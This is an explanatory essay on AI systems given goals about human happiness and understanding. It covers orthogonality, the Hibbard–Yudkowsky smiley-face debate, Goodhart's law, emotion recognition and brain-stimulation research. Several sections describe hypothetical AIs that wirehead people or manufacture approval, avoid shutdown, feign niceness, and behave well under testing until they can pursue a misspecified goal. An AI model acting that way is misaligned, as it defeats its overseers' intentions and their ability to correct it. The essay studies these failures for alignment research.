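# AI goals about human happiness, satisfaction and understanding, and the psychological knowledge they require

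## Goals about minds and the knowledge they call for

Some of the goals people give to artificial intelligence (AI) systems are mental-state goals, whose success depends on what people feel, judge, believe or understand. A company may want a chatbot that leaves its users satisfied, a school may want a tutoring program that makes pupils understand fractions, and writers on the future of AI have long discussed machines built to make people happy. To pursue a mental-state goal well, a system needs to know what the state is, how to tell whether a person is in it, what causes it, and how people differ. Psychologists and neuroscientists have only partly answered these questions. How much this gap matters for AI depends on how much of the knowledge a capable system would pick up for other reasons.

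### Objective, world model, planner

An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring something about. It has roughly three parts. The objective, or final goal, is what the agent pursues for its own sake. The world model predicts what will happen, including what would follow from the agent's own actions. The planner searches for actions whose predicted results score well on the objective.

Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, puts this into the standard mathematics of sequential decisions. The world is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the next state follows with a probability that depends on both. The agent never sees s directly, only an observation o, which may reveal a lot about the state or very little. A reward function r(s, a) scores progress on the task, and the agent looks for the behaviour with the highest expected total reward.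 Real systems seldom separate these parts (a single network can learn both to predict and to act), but the division helps show where a given piece of knowledge belongs. Zhu assumes a ready-made reward function for simplicity, and notes in a footnote that designing one is an engineering problem in its own right. For goals about minds, designing the reward function is much of the difficulty.

Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are the main present example of a broad world model. Developers first pretrain a network to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoner. It usually includes fine-tuning, which is further training on data chosen for one purpose, and reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it receives a higher numerical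 reward. Pretraining is a case of general modelling, which means learning to predict the world broadly without a particular final goal. The training text contains many descriptions of events, actions and consequences, and much of it is about how people feel and why. Zhu thinks that a network may acquire an implicit model of the world by learning to predict this text.

### The orthogonality thesis and the paying alien

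The best-known account of how an agent's goals relate to its intelligence is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary," meaning that more or less any degree of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and his examples of goals are deliberately pointless, such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or maximising the number of paperclips. The thesis concerns which agents are possible, and Bostrom adds that building a chosen goal into a system might still be hard in practice. He says that simple goals like maximising paperclips would be easier to build in than human-like values.

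In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong explains that if an agent works from an explicit utility function, a numerical score over outcomes, a designer can replace that function without changing the agent's planning or data analysis. He also imagines an oracle, a superintelligent system that only answers questions about consequences. A lesser agent with any goal G could ask the oracle what each option would lead to and choose the one best for G. Together they would amount to a superintelligent agent with goal G, and the same predictions could serve any other goal. Armstrong leaves out goals so complicated that merely checking them would cripple the agent. Where he pairs goals with reward signals, he refers to "measurable" goals and sets aside the difficulties of measurement.

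A strong form of the thesis also appears in Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on a reference site where the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out much of his thinking. It holds that an agent that pursues a goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. The entry's test case is a credible offer from an alien to pay a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People who took up the offer would face two factual questions, how many paperclips a given policy would produce and how to find a policy that produces many. Neither poses any special intellectual problem, so an agent with paperclips as its final goal could reason about them at least as well as people who make them for the money. If the alien instead paid for a state of the universe whose digital fingerprint, under a standard scrambling function, was zero, people would not know where to begin, and neither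 would an agent with that final goal.

Jessica Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* rejects the strong form of the orthogonality thesis. She reads it as a claim about program length: the code for an agent should be about as long as the code for its intelligence plus the code for its goal. She doubts that agents divide neatly into these two parts. Representing a sufficiently complex goal may require a sufficiently intelligent agent, and as an agent learns more, the concepts its designers used to state the goal may stop fitting its picture of the world. She grants that her argument is informal. The problem she describes is worse for happiness than for paperclips, because "happiness" was never a very precise word.

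Suppose the alien now makes a second offer and pays for making people happy. The paperclip contractor has to learn about steel, machinery, freight and labour law, but nearly all of that knowledge would be useful in many other businesses. The knowledge specific to the contract is what a paperclip is and how to count one, which could be learned in an afternoon. The happiness contractor would first want to know exactly what the alien is paying for, then how the alien will check, what works, and on whom. Arbital makes this kind of reservation when it says that possible designs include AIs that are nice, to the extent that a person paid a billion dollars to be nice could say how to do it.

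This is consistent with the thesis. If the job is hard for paid humans, it is hard for the agent too, and the agent is still as tractable as its goal. But neither the weak nor the strong version of the thesis determines how much the agent must learn for that goal alone. *A testable approach to AI value alignment*, a forum post, similarly distinguishes a complete goal, such as making paperclips, from goals that name a property whose details, including psychological facts, have yet to be discovered. The post also expresses the hope that inquiry into such properties might lead intelligent systems to converge on sound values. That is a much larger claim than the distinction itself, and an agent could also learn exactly what makes people happy because its goal is to prevent their happiness.

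### Defining the extra knowledge

Goal-specific knowledge is knowledge that one goal needs and that general modelling has not already supplied. For a given world model, set of available actions and level of accuracy, it can be measured by the extra data or experiments needed to predict the target under each action to that accuracy.

The amount therefore shrinks as the shared world model improves, and grows with the accuracy demanded and the strangeness of the actions. A system that can only choose its words needs to know less than one that can prescribe drugs. The phrase "under each available action" matters because a record of which people are happy does not by itself predict what would make the others happy. Zhu cautions that standard language pretraining does not guarantee reliable predictions under unfamiliar interventions or over long interactions.

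*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) studies a related problem, in which an agent first explores an environment without any reward, then receives a reward function and must compute a near-optimal policy from the data it has already collected. The paper proves that one well-gathered data set is enough for any number of reward functions. However, the number of trials needed to gather it grows with the square of the number of states in the environment, whereas an agent that knows its reward in advance needs a number that grows only in proportion to the number of states. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found essentially no such difference in environments with a certain linear structure.

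These results suggest that once an agent has a general model, it needs only more computation to pursue a new goal, provided it is given the reward function or observes the reward as it goes along. Jin and colleagues say that learning the reward is typically not a statistical obstacle, because an agent that has visited every significant state often enough has also seen the rewards there. That is true of a maze, but an agent could go through every possible turn of a conversation without seeing how the other person felt.

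### What has to be known

The knowledge in question divides into four kinds, and each has its place in Zhu's mathematics.

The reward function defines what counts as the target mental state, so predictions can't settle whether the alien is rewarding pleasure or contentment. More data about people can help only indirectly, by clarifying what the person who set the goal meant.

If an agent knows how a hidden state affects what it observes, it can use Bayes' rule to infer the probable state from its observations, as engineers do when they track an aircraft from noisy radar. With a feeling, that link is itself unknown. The usual instrument is self-report, a person's own answer about a mental state, generally on a numbered scale, and there is no independent reading of the feeling against which to calibrate the answer. So in practice the agent works from a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place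 of the intended state, such as a rating in place of satisfaction. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it. Arbital reports a related doubt from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He gives significant probability, though not the most, to the possibility that powerful systems can stably hold only some goals, perhaps because only direct functions of sense data allow adequate supervision during training. In that case, a system might stably hold a goal about ratings, which are sense data, but not one about satisfaction itself.

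Knowing what causes the mental state is part of knowing the probabilities that one state of the world will lead to another. This is ordinary causal knowledge, and the part that most resembles metallurgy. Unlike metallurgy, it requires experiments on human subjects, who may refuse to take part and who take months to show a lasting effect.

Because people differ, each new person is, in Zhu's terms, a new environment, a set of conditions that stays fixed during an episode but that the agent must infer from its history. These differences also affect detection, since two people who feel the same may rate themselves seven and five out of ten. In a review of the evidence behind its well-being surveys, the OECD treats such differences in scale use with caution but still judges the data meaningful for policy.

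### Affect, satisfaction, wants and understanding

"Make people happy" could name several targets, and a person can do well on one while doing badly on another. Affect is the pleasant or unpleasant feeling a person has at a given time. Life satisfaction is a person's overall judgement of how their life is going. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) describes a suffering artist who cares little about her own moods and wholeheartedly affirms her life, so her satisfaction is high and her affect dismal. It also describes a deeply distressed person who keeps busy enough for most moments to be pleasant but breaks down in tears when things go quiet. This person does well on a count of pleasant moments, though hardly anyone would call the underlying emotional condition good.

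Satisfaction is also a loose measure because it depends on the standard people set. Someone might reasonably be satisfied with a life they rate two out of ten, or only with a nine. A cancer patient may be more satisfied with his life than before the diagnosis because he has come to value fortitude and gratitude, even though he believes he is worse off. An AI agent could therefore raise satisfaction by persuading people to expect less, which its designers might not want.

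Whether people get what they want depends mostly on facts outside their heads. A parent who wants her son to be safe has what she wants if he is safe, whatever she believes, and an agent that merely reassured her would have failed. Understanding is closer to an ability than to a feeling. A pupil who understands fractions can use them on a problem she has not met before. Pupils can also feel quite sure they understand fractions and be wrong, so self-report is a poorer guide to understanding than to mood.

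Statisticians have settled some of this by convention. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), a set of guidelines for national surveys, separates life evaluation, affect, and eudaimonia (the sense that one is living well and doing worthwhile things). By 2023 close to 90% of OECD countries were collecting data on life satisfaction and had converged on a standard measure, so an agent told to raise life satisfaction would at least have an agreed question to start from. Their measures of affect and eudaimonia still differed.

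### What a forecasting error costs

An example with invented numbers shows how missing knowledge can reduce the satisfaction an agent produces. The agent aims to raise life satisfaction on a ten-point scale and can choose policy A, which would add 0.3 points per person, or policy B, which would add 0.1. It has only forecasts of these effects, and it picks the policy with the higher forecast. The forecast errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.4. A's forecast exceeds B's by 0.2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4 × √2, or about 0.57, so the agent picks B about 36% of the time. Each time it does, it forgoes 0.2 points per person, which makes the average loss about 0.07 points per person.

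Halving the error in each forecast cuts the share of wrong choices to about 24% and the average loss to about 0.05. If the error comes from small samples, halving it takes four times the data, for a gain of roughly 0.02 points per person. That gain may justify collecting the extra data for a country but not for a town.

An error common to both forecasts would do no harm. If the agent overrates every policy by a full point, A still comes out ahead, so the agent only needs to know the differences between its options, which requires much less than a theory of happiness. Having more options, however, calls for more accurate forecasts. If the agent has ten policies, each truly worth 0.1 points, and its forecasts have the original independent errors of 0.4, the policy it picks will have an average forecast of about 0.7. Picking the highest forecast mostly selects the largest error, which is one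 way Goodhart's law arises.

### A separate bill, or knowledge acquired anyway

One position is that an AI with goals about minds must do a lot of extra work to learn what those goals require. Mental states are hidden and their definitions disputed, experiments are slow and ethically limited, and some of the learning must be repeated for each person. General modelling may also discard information the goal requires. Zhu notes that a learned representation can preserve features that are easy to predict while losing information that matters for decisions. A base model learns to predict what people write about their feelings, which is different from what they feel. The old dispute over whether a machine rewarded for human happiness would settle for smiling faces is partly about how hard this extra learning is.

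The opposing view is that any agent that must deal with people acquires psychological knowledge, whatever its goal. A paperclip maximiser has to hire, bargain and avoid being shut down, so it must predict what people want, believe and resent. Arbital lists pretending to be nice among its possible strategies, and to pretend well it would need some idea of what people like. Some writers go further and argue that any adequate world model must include minds.

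A theorem in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives this view some formal support. It concerns an agent that can pursue many goals, each a chain of up to n sub-goals, and that succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent. By offering the agent either-or choices and observing which it takes, one can recover the probability P of any transition in its environment, with an error of at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). If P is 0.5 and the agent performs optimally on chains of 51 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.1; for chains of 201, it is at most 0.05. An agent this competent must therefore have a model of its environment, though an agent that pursues only immediate results need not have one.

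The proof assumes that the agent fully observes its environment, which no agent can do with minds, although *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partially observed environments. A harder limitation is that the recovered model covers only the states used to describe the environment, and its relative errors can be large for rare transitions. An agent that is good at getting people to sign, buy and cooperate must have a sound model of when they do those things. It needs to model their feelings only as far as those feelings show in their behavior. Someone may be miserable for years and still buy paperclips as before, in which case the agent could predict the purchases without modeling the misery.

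## Hibbard's proposal for a machine rewarded by human happiness

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed an early design for a machine with human happiness as its final goal. *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001) starts from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. Hibbard expected such laws to fail because every law is ambiguous and somebody has to judge how it applies. He worried that a superintelligent machine might look for loopholes in its laws, as a lawyer would. He suggested instead choosing what rewards the machine and letting it learn its behaviour from those rewards.

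In Hibbard's design, engineers first build a fairly simple machine that learns to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They then build the trained recogniser into a more intelligent machine as its fixed reward function, so that people's happiness reinforces the machine's behaviour and their unhappiness discourages it. The second machine also learns to make forecasts as part of its world model, and its forecasts of future happiness can serve as rewards too.

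In a companion paper, *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard wrote that learning to recognise happiness "should not be difficult" for relatively simple machines. He thought intelligent machines would gain their wider knowledge of people through business, as they developed in Internet servers, paid for themselves by selling services, and came to know billions of customers well. If so, an AI would acquire most of its psychological knowledge for commercial reasons, whatever its goal, and a goal of human happiness would require only the recogniser in addition.

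### The smiley-face objection

In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter on the risks of AI that used Hibbard's design as an example of technical failure. *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006) quotes the passage. In it, a neural network has learned to tell smiling faces from frowning ones. If the network put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling person, a superintelligence with that network as its reward might fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces".

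Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about this for ten days on public mailing lists. In his first message, *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), Hibbard wrote that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than a human being, which would not mistake a molecule for a person. In a blunter public reply, he accused Yudkowsky of assuming an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a face.

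The charge of contradiction is weaker than it looks, at least against the 2001 design. Hibbard describes reinforcement learning as a framework that separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them, so a machine can plan brilliantly in pursuit of a crude reward. In the 2001 paper, a relatively simple machine supplies the reward and engineers hard-wire it. Yudkowsky replied along these lines on 6 June 2006, writing that nobody hands the AI its code to look over and return if the code does the wrong thing, because "The AI *is* the code." He added that the system cannot make molecular smileys while it is weak, so nobody ever labels one as a mistake, and that by the time it can make them, the programmers' frowns are far outweighed by an astronomical number of tiny smiles.

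### Telling things apart and deciding what counts

In a message of 12 June 2006, Yudkowsky distinguished two abilities that Hibbard's reply had conflated, discrimination and classification. Any computer can discriminate between two photographs by checking whether their pixels match, but classifying them as happy or unhappy requires information that the photographs do not contain. He imagined training an AI on three smiles marked positive and a collection of dogs, cats, boats and cars marked negative. The mature AI then encounters galaxies, nanofactories and molecular smileys. A rule that counts only the human smiles as positive fits the training data perfectly, and so does a rule that also counts the smileys. A superintelligence would see the difference between a smiley and a person, but the training data would not determine whether that difference matters.

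Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, compared the number of possible concepts with the number that labelled examples can rule out. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures. A concept classifies each picture as a yes or a no, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. Each labelled picture eliminates half of those remaining. A learner with no preference among concepts would therefore need a label for every possible picture, and any learner that needs fewer must have an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to favour some concepts over others.

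A good world model can supply such a bias. If it has already narrowed the possibilities to a million candidate concepts, as few as twenty yes-or-no labels could single one out, since 2^20 is slightly more than a million. But the labels have to come from cases to which some candidates apply and others don't. "Smiling person" and "smiling person or molecular smiley" apply to exactly the same photographs from ordinary life, so no number of those photographs would distinguish them.

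Yudkowsky illustrates the same danger with a story about the US Army that he says may never have happened. Researchers trained a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest, and it then classified 100 further photographs correctly. But the Pentagon found that it did no better than chance. The tank photographs came from cloudy days and the forest photographs from sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather instead of the tanks. The researchers could not have found the mistake with the 100 further photographs, because those also had cloudy skies for tanks and sunny skies for forest.

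In a message of 15 June 2006, Hibbard answered that people broadly agree on how to classify things, and could not understand one another otherwise. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as people do if it was rewarded for agreeing with them. He accepted Yudkowsky's suggestion that "classify in the same way humans do" was a better description than accurate recognition. By then he had also dropped the hard-wired recogniser. In a 2004 revision, one set of processes keeps learning to recognise people and their happiness, reinforced when those people agree, while another learns behaviour that makes them happy.

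The revision helps when the world changes, but it replaces one proxy with another, human agreement, which the machine can also produce easily. Yudkowsky replaced the molecular smileys in his example with molecular loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" People also disagree about some cases. *Magical Categories* gives the example of Terri Schiavo, an American patient with severe brain damage whose family was divided over whether to keep her alive. An AI could not learn how to classify her from pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece, because nobody there had faced the question. Hibbard granted that there would be ambiguous cases and minor disagreements, but he thought nearly everyone agreed at least on the category "human".

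### Powell and the pleasure centres

On 7 June 2006, halfway through the argument, Hibbard asked for a harder test case than smiley faces. He challenged Yudkowsky to show that a machine meeting six conditions could succeed at intelligence through reinforcement learning and still fail at friendliness. Hibbard's message of 8 June quotes the conditions in full.

Half of the list is about knowledge. The machine recognises people and their emotions as accurately as any human does, and keeps relearning this as people change. It develops a model of each person, what makes them happy in the long term, and how people affect one another's happiness.

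The other conditions set how the reward is calculated. Dead people count as maximally unhappy, the total does not improve merely because the population grows or shrinks, and unhappiness weighs more than happiness. The rule about the dead addresses a danger Hibbard had noticed in 2001. If two people score eight and two out of ten, the average is five, and killing the unhappy one would raise it to eight. Counting the dead person as zero instead lowers the average to four.

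Robin Lee Powell, another member of the list, replied that the scheme "immediately and obviously falls" to a machine that finds people's pleasure centres (brain regions whose electrical stimulation is supposed to feel good) and leaves them switched on. Hibbard answered that the machine should go by expressions of long-term life satisfaction instead of immediate pleasure, citing psychologists' distinction between pleasure and eudaimonia. Powell responded that holding the pleasure centres on *is* long-term life satisfaction, and that if it isn't, the machine can hold on the "satisfaction centers" instead.

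Hibbard replied that most people would not recognise someone in that condition as satisfied with life. They recognise satisfaction in people who are physically and socially active, have love and meaningful work, and enjoy curious conversation. The machine would recognise satisfaction in the same way. He then asked why a machine that understood people as well as Powell did would do something to them that Powell could plainly see they would not want.

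Powell objected that the machine cared only about what made people happy, whereas "*I* care about what people say they want." Hibbard countered that people express their emotions partly through what they say and their whole way of living, so the machine would take these into account. Powell replied that he had a complex moral system, while the machine had a single reward that no patch could make sufficient. Hibbard was open to the idea that the machine might need other motives. He thought that sympathy for everyone, worked out through many social interactions, would itself produce a moral system, and said that the most moral parts of himself seemed to come from concern for other people's happiness.

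Hibbard's reply about recognition excludes the electrodes, but it broadens "happiness" to include much of what Powell meant by a moral system. Someone with permanently stimulated pleasure centres might well rate their own life satisfaction at ten. Hibbard's version depends instead on what onlookers would say, and his list of love, work and conversation describes a life that onlookers approve of. The machine would then need to know what people value in a life as well as how they feel, and its reward would have to track both.

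### Three different failures

Powell, Hibbard and Yudkowsky were often discussing different possible failures. A machine might fail because it does not know which people are happy or what would make them happy. More data and a better world model can fix this, so Hibbard's appeals to superior intelligence are good answers to this problem.

A machine's world model might also represent accurately who is happy while its reward tracks something else, as with the molecular smileys. The world model can represent the fact that the smileys feel nothing, and the planner will still make them because the reward counts smiles. The system lacks a link between its reward and knowledge it already has, so better psychology in the world model would only make it more effective at getting smiles.

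Even if the reward tracked happiness exactly, people might want other things as well. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) explore this possibility in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, using the neuroscience of their day. On the view they report, pleasure is a "gloss" that small regions of the brain called hedonic hotspots add to sensations. A powerful machine told to maximise pleasure could use drugs or surgery to add the gloss to everything people feel, or rebuild their brains so that lying motionless on the ground felt better than anything else. Such a plan is feasible because the machine has a precise definition of pleasure, more precise than any psychologist could have given Hibbard.

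According to Muehlhauser and Helm, switching the goal from pleasure to desire satisfaction gives a similar result. People's desires conflict with other people's and often with each other, so it would be easier to make everyone want to lie on the ground than to build a world that suits them all. Muehlhauser and Helm infer from our dislike of such outcomes that pleasure is not the only thing we value. Some utilitarians would say that the dislike is a prejudice against a strange but excellent life. The inference matters for design even if it doesn't persuade them, because someone who asks for a happiness machine and dislikes the result has evidently asked for the wrong thing.

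### Bostrom's smiles

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, calls outcomes of this sort perverse instantiations, in which the AI satisfies the stated goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who stated it. An AI told to make us smile paralyses human facial muscles into constant beaming smiles. If the programmers add that it must not interfere directly with the muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. An AI told to make us happy implants electrodes in our pleasure centres.

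These are real smiles on real human faces, so Hibbard's reply that a good recogniser would reject molecular pictures does not apply to them. *Magical Categories* also supposes that Hibbard succeeds in conveying exactly which expressions he would call a smile. Even then, the AI would behave well only while pleasing its programmers was its only way of producing smiles. Bostrom gives the parallel case of an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do so only by being useful. Once it can implant electrodes, its behaviour changes although its goal has not. Its good conduct during testing would therefore be weak evidence of which goal it had.

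Bostrom also explains why a programmer can't just write down the right goal. Programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, so the programmer would ultimately have to define it in terms of mathematical operations and the contents of memory. A philosopher's paraphrase, such as the enjoyment of human potential, replaces one undefined phrase with another. This argument fits a hand-written utility function, but it applies less well to a system that has learned a usable concept of happiness from text. Somebody would still have to connect that concept to the system's reward.

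### Loosemore's charge of incoherence

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) revived Hibbard's complaint in a more general form. The title refers to a scenario in which a computer programmed to maximise pleasure puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore, a mathematician and AI researcher at Wells College, found it odd to call such a machine superintelligent, since we would doubt the sanity of a person who proposed putting everyone in bottles to make them happy.

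Loosemore argues that any intelligent system knows its reasoning can go wrong, because its concepts are vague, its knowledge is incomplete and its designers make mistakes. If the programmers tell the machine that the drip is such a design error, the scenario can go ahead only if the machine replies "I don't care." The machine would then be treating its own conclusion as beyond question while knowing that its conclusions are fallible, which he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. He thinks a machine that noticed this conflict would redesign itself to remove it. He also thinks the scenarios assume an old-fashioned logical architecture with one explicit goal. He recommends an architecture that satisfies many weak constraints at once, as brains do, and cites the roughly seven billion living people as working examples.

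One reply is that the machine can correctly believe both that a plan is not what its designers meant and that the plan scores highest on its objective. The programmers' protest is evidence about their intentions, but it would be a reason to change the plan only if the objective referred to those intentions. Bostrom says much the same about the electrodes: the AI may well understand that we did not mean this, but its goal is to make us happy, and what we meant matters to it only as a means to that goal.

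Loosemore's seven billion examples are also evidence against his view. A technical agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, notes that people who learn what natural selection "intended" sex for do not start to abhor contraceptives. Their brains have the architecture Loosemore recommends, and they continue to pursue their own aims even though they understand the process that shaped them.

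Loosemore makes a stronger case about the remedy of having the machine check its plans with the programmers. Yudkowsky had objected that a machine told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might rewire their brains to be satisfied. Loosemore asks why it would do this before checking with them, if it was supposed to check first. The answer depends on how the designers built the check. Scoring the machine on approval gives it a reason to manufacture approval. A rule against acting without prior consent does not obviously do so, though the designers would still have to define consent. Loosemore was also right that nobody in 2014 had a general-purpose logical AI on which to base confident predictions.

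### Language models and the old argument

By 2023, AI systems could predict what people would think of a galaxy full of smileys. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that this should have changed some minds at MIRI. He granted that nobody there had thought a superintelligence would fail to understand human values. But he argued that they had expected it to be difficult to obtain an explicit function that people could consult and that would rate outcomes roughly as an ordinary person does. GPT-4, OpenAI's language model of that year, came close to providing one, since anybody could describe an outcome to it, ask whether it was good, and get a sensible answer. Barnett added that this did not show that GPT-4 cared about human values.

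Yudkowsky responded in the comments on Barnett's post that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said the hard part was shaping what the system prefers. In his view, the complexity of human wishes matters because all of that detail has to get into the system's preferences, and the ability to predict those wishes does not make the system share them. Barnett answered that this rebutted a claim he had explicitly said he was not making.

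A commenter then offered a summary that Barnett accepted as reasonably accurate. If values are complicated, the specification of a good goal must be long, and finding it by luck is unlikely. With GPT-4, though, the specification could be as short as "call GPT-4 and ask it what is good". One reply was that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves anything. Others found this comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks the context of the decision, while a language model could share the AI's own world model and follow its reasoning as it happens.

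Another participant described the relevant quantity as the complexity of the objective *given* the world model, which is very close to goal-specific knowledge. Barnett has a strong case on this measure. Hibbard planned to train a recogniser on faces and voices from scratch, and pretraining on text has since supplied a broad concept of happiness that already excludes molecular smileys. Current practice also resembles Hibbard's two steps, since developers train a reward model on people's ratings and use it to reward another model. The commenter Stephen McAleese noted that the reward model starts out as a copy of the pretrained language model, so it should contain all of that model's knowledge.

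Barnett quotes Rob Bensinger of MIRI acknowledging that he and Yudkowsky had not foreseen such language ability so early. In 2010 Yudkowsky had applauded a remark that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. If AI can understand language long before it has that kind of power, people can use that ability while building the more powerful systems.

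The dispute left open whether the borrowed judgement would stay reliable once an AI optimised for it. A model can rate ordinary outcomes as well as the average person and still overrate some very strange ones. A planner that searches for the highest rating will tend to find those, as Goodhart's law predicts. Vojta Kovarik, one of Barnett's critics, conceded that existing language models do care about people's preferences, but said the problem had always been to get powerful systems to care *robustly*, including under much stronger optimisation. A page titled *If AIs are trained on human data*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that "Caring in exactly the right way is a narrow target", so humanlike concepts might become part of an AI's drives without making those drives good.

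Barnett restated his view a year later with more emphasis on behaviour. In the old thought experiments, machines followed instructions so literally that the results were disastrous, whereas language models mostly do what the user meant. That counts against the idea that a machine would understand its instructions and still follow them to the letter. But the evidence is limited because, as in Bostrom's story of the sponsor, a system whose goal is slightly wrong can also behave well until it finds a better way to pursue that goal.

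### Reading happiness from faces

Hibbard's proposal started from the assumption that a simple machine could learto recognise happiness in a face. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the evidence on how reliably six emotions, including happiness, produce their expected facial expressions, how specific each expression is to its emotion, and whether the findings generalise across situations and cultures. They found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance, but often feel an emotion without making the expected face, and make the face without feeling the emotion. Barrett has said that people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry.

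A further complication is that people direct smiles at one another. In 1979 Robert Kraut and Robert Johnston reported that ten-pin bowlers smiled far more when facing their friends than when looking at the pins, even after a good score. José-Miguel Fernández-Dols and María-Angeles Ruiz-Belda later watched Olympic gold medallists during their award ceremonies. The winners were presumably happy throughout, but they smiled mostly while interacting with officials and the public.

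A single smile might be only weak evidence of happiness. Suppose someone is happy half the time and smiles in 40% of happy moments and 20% of other moments. By Bayes' rule, seeing a smile raises the probability that the person is happy from 50% to 67%, and seeing no smile lowers it to 43%. A machine that watched for months could average out much of this noise. It would do worse once it began to act on what it saw, because jokes, social pressure and a rule that staff must smile at customers all change how smiling relates to feeling.

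Later research has not re-established a simple link between emotions and facial expressions. A 2021 meta-analysis by Juan Durán and Fernández-Dols found that the full predicted expression accompanied the emotion in only a small minority of cases. A study by Alan Cowen and colleagues in the same year gave more support to universal patterns. They used a neural network to analyse six million videos from 144 countries and found that 16 types of facial expression tended to occur in similar contexts, such as weddings or sports, around the world. But they had no record of what the people in the videos felt.

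Modern AI models do well on standard tests of emotional understanding. In 2025, Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six language models five such tests. The models averaged 81% correct, compared with 56% for the human participants in earlier studies. The questions were written descriptions of situations, with an answer key based on expert judgment or theory. The same year, Benjamin Nelson and colleagues showed several general-purpose models photographs of actors posing emotions. The best models performed about as well as people, although they often misread fear.

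Neither study tested whether a model could correctly identify a feeling that people in general would get wrong. An actor posing happiness may feel nothing in particular, but the answer scored as correct is the emotion the actor was told to show. The scores are therefore good evidence for Hibbard's claim that a machine can learn to "classify in the same way humans do", but weak evidence that it can tell who is happy. If people share a mistaken belief about what scowls mean, a machine rewarded for agreeing with them will learn the mistake.

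European law reflects some of this scepticism. Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, with exceptions for medical and safety uses. The Act's preamble expresses serious concern about the scientific basis of such systems because of their limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, the same shortcomings Barrett and her colleagues identified. It also cites the imbalance of power at work and in school, so better technology would not necessarily end the ban.

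The prohibition covers only inferences from biometric data such as faces and voices. The European Commission's guidelines exclude systems that work only from written text, so a chatbot that guesses an employee's mood from typed messages falls outside the prohibition. The Act also distinguishes expressions from emotions, so software that detects a smile does not count as emotion recognition unless someone uses the smile to infer how the person feels.

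## Producing pleasure and lifting mood by stimulating the brain

In objecting to Hibbard, Powell assumed that a capable machine could find people's pleasure centres and keep stimulating them. The machine would need to know where to stimulate, with what current and for how long, and how to check that the person felt pleasure. Researchers have put electrodes into the brains of animals and patients since the 1950s, and checking what someone feels has proved at least as hard as delivering the current.

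### Lever-pressing in rats and people

In Donald Hebb's laboratory at McGill University, James Olds gave a rat a quarter-second burst of current through an electrode in its brain whenever it approached one corner of an open field. The rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last shock, according to a memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024). Olds had more or less expected it to avoid the corner, since other researchers had just found that brain stimulation could drive animals away. Olds and Milner (1954) then showed in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* that rats would press a lever to stimulate themselves. Some of Olds's rats pressed up to 5,000 times an hour and went on for 24 hours without rest, according to Macmillan's textbook illustration *Lever pressing for electrical stimulation to the brain*.

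Researchers found many such sites in an early survey, in which they placed 76 electrodes more or less at random in the midbrains and forebrains of rats. The rats sought more stimulation at 36 of the sites, avoided it at 11, and seemed indifferent at the rest. W. W. Roberts found that cats learned to escape a current in the hypothalamus once it had started but did not learn to avoid it beforehand. He suggested that the onset might be rewarding and the continuation unpleasant. If so, leaving the current on at those sites would be a poor way to produce pleasure.

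The human evidence comes from a handful of cases, most of them from the psychiatrist Robert Heath at Tulane University in New Orleans. In 1963 Heath described two men who could stimulate different parts of their own brains by pressing buttons. One, who had narcolepsy, said that stimulating a site in the septal region felt good, as if he were building up to an orgasm, and he sometimes pressed frantically because the orgasm never came. The other, who had epilepsy, most often pressed a button that stimulated his thalamus, though it was not the site he found most pleasant. He said it almost brought back a memory, and he kept pressing to try to recall it.

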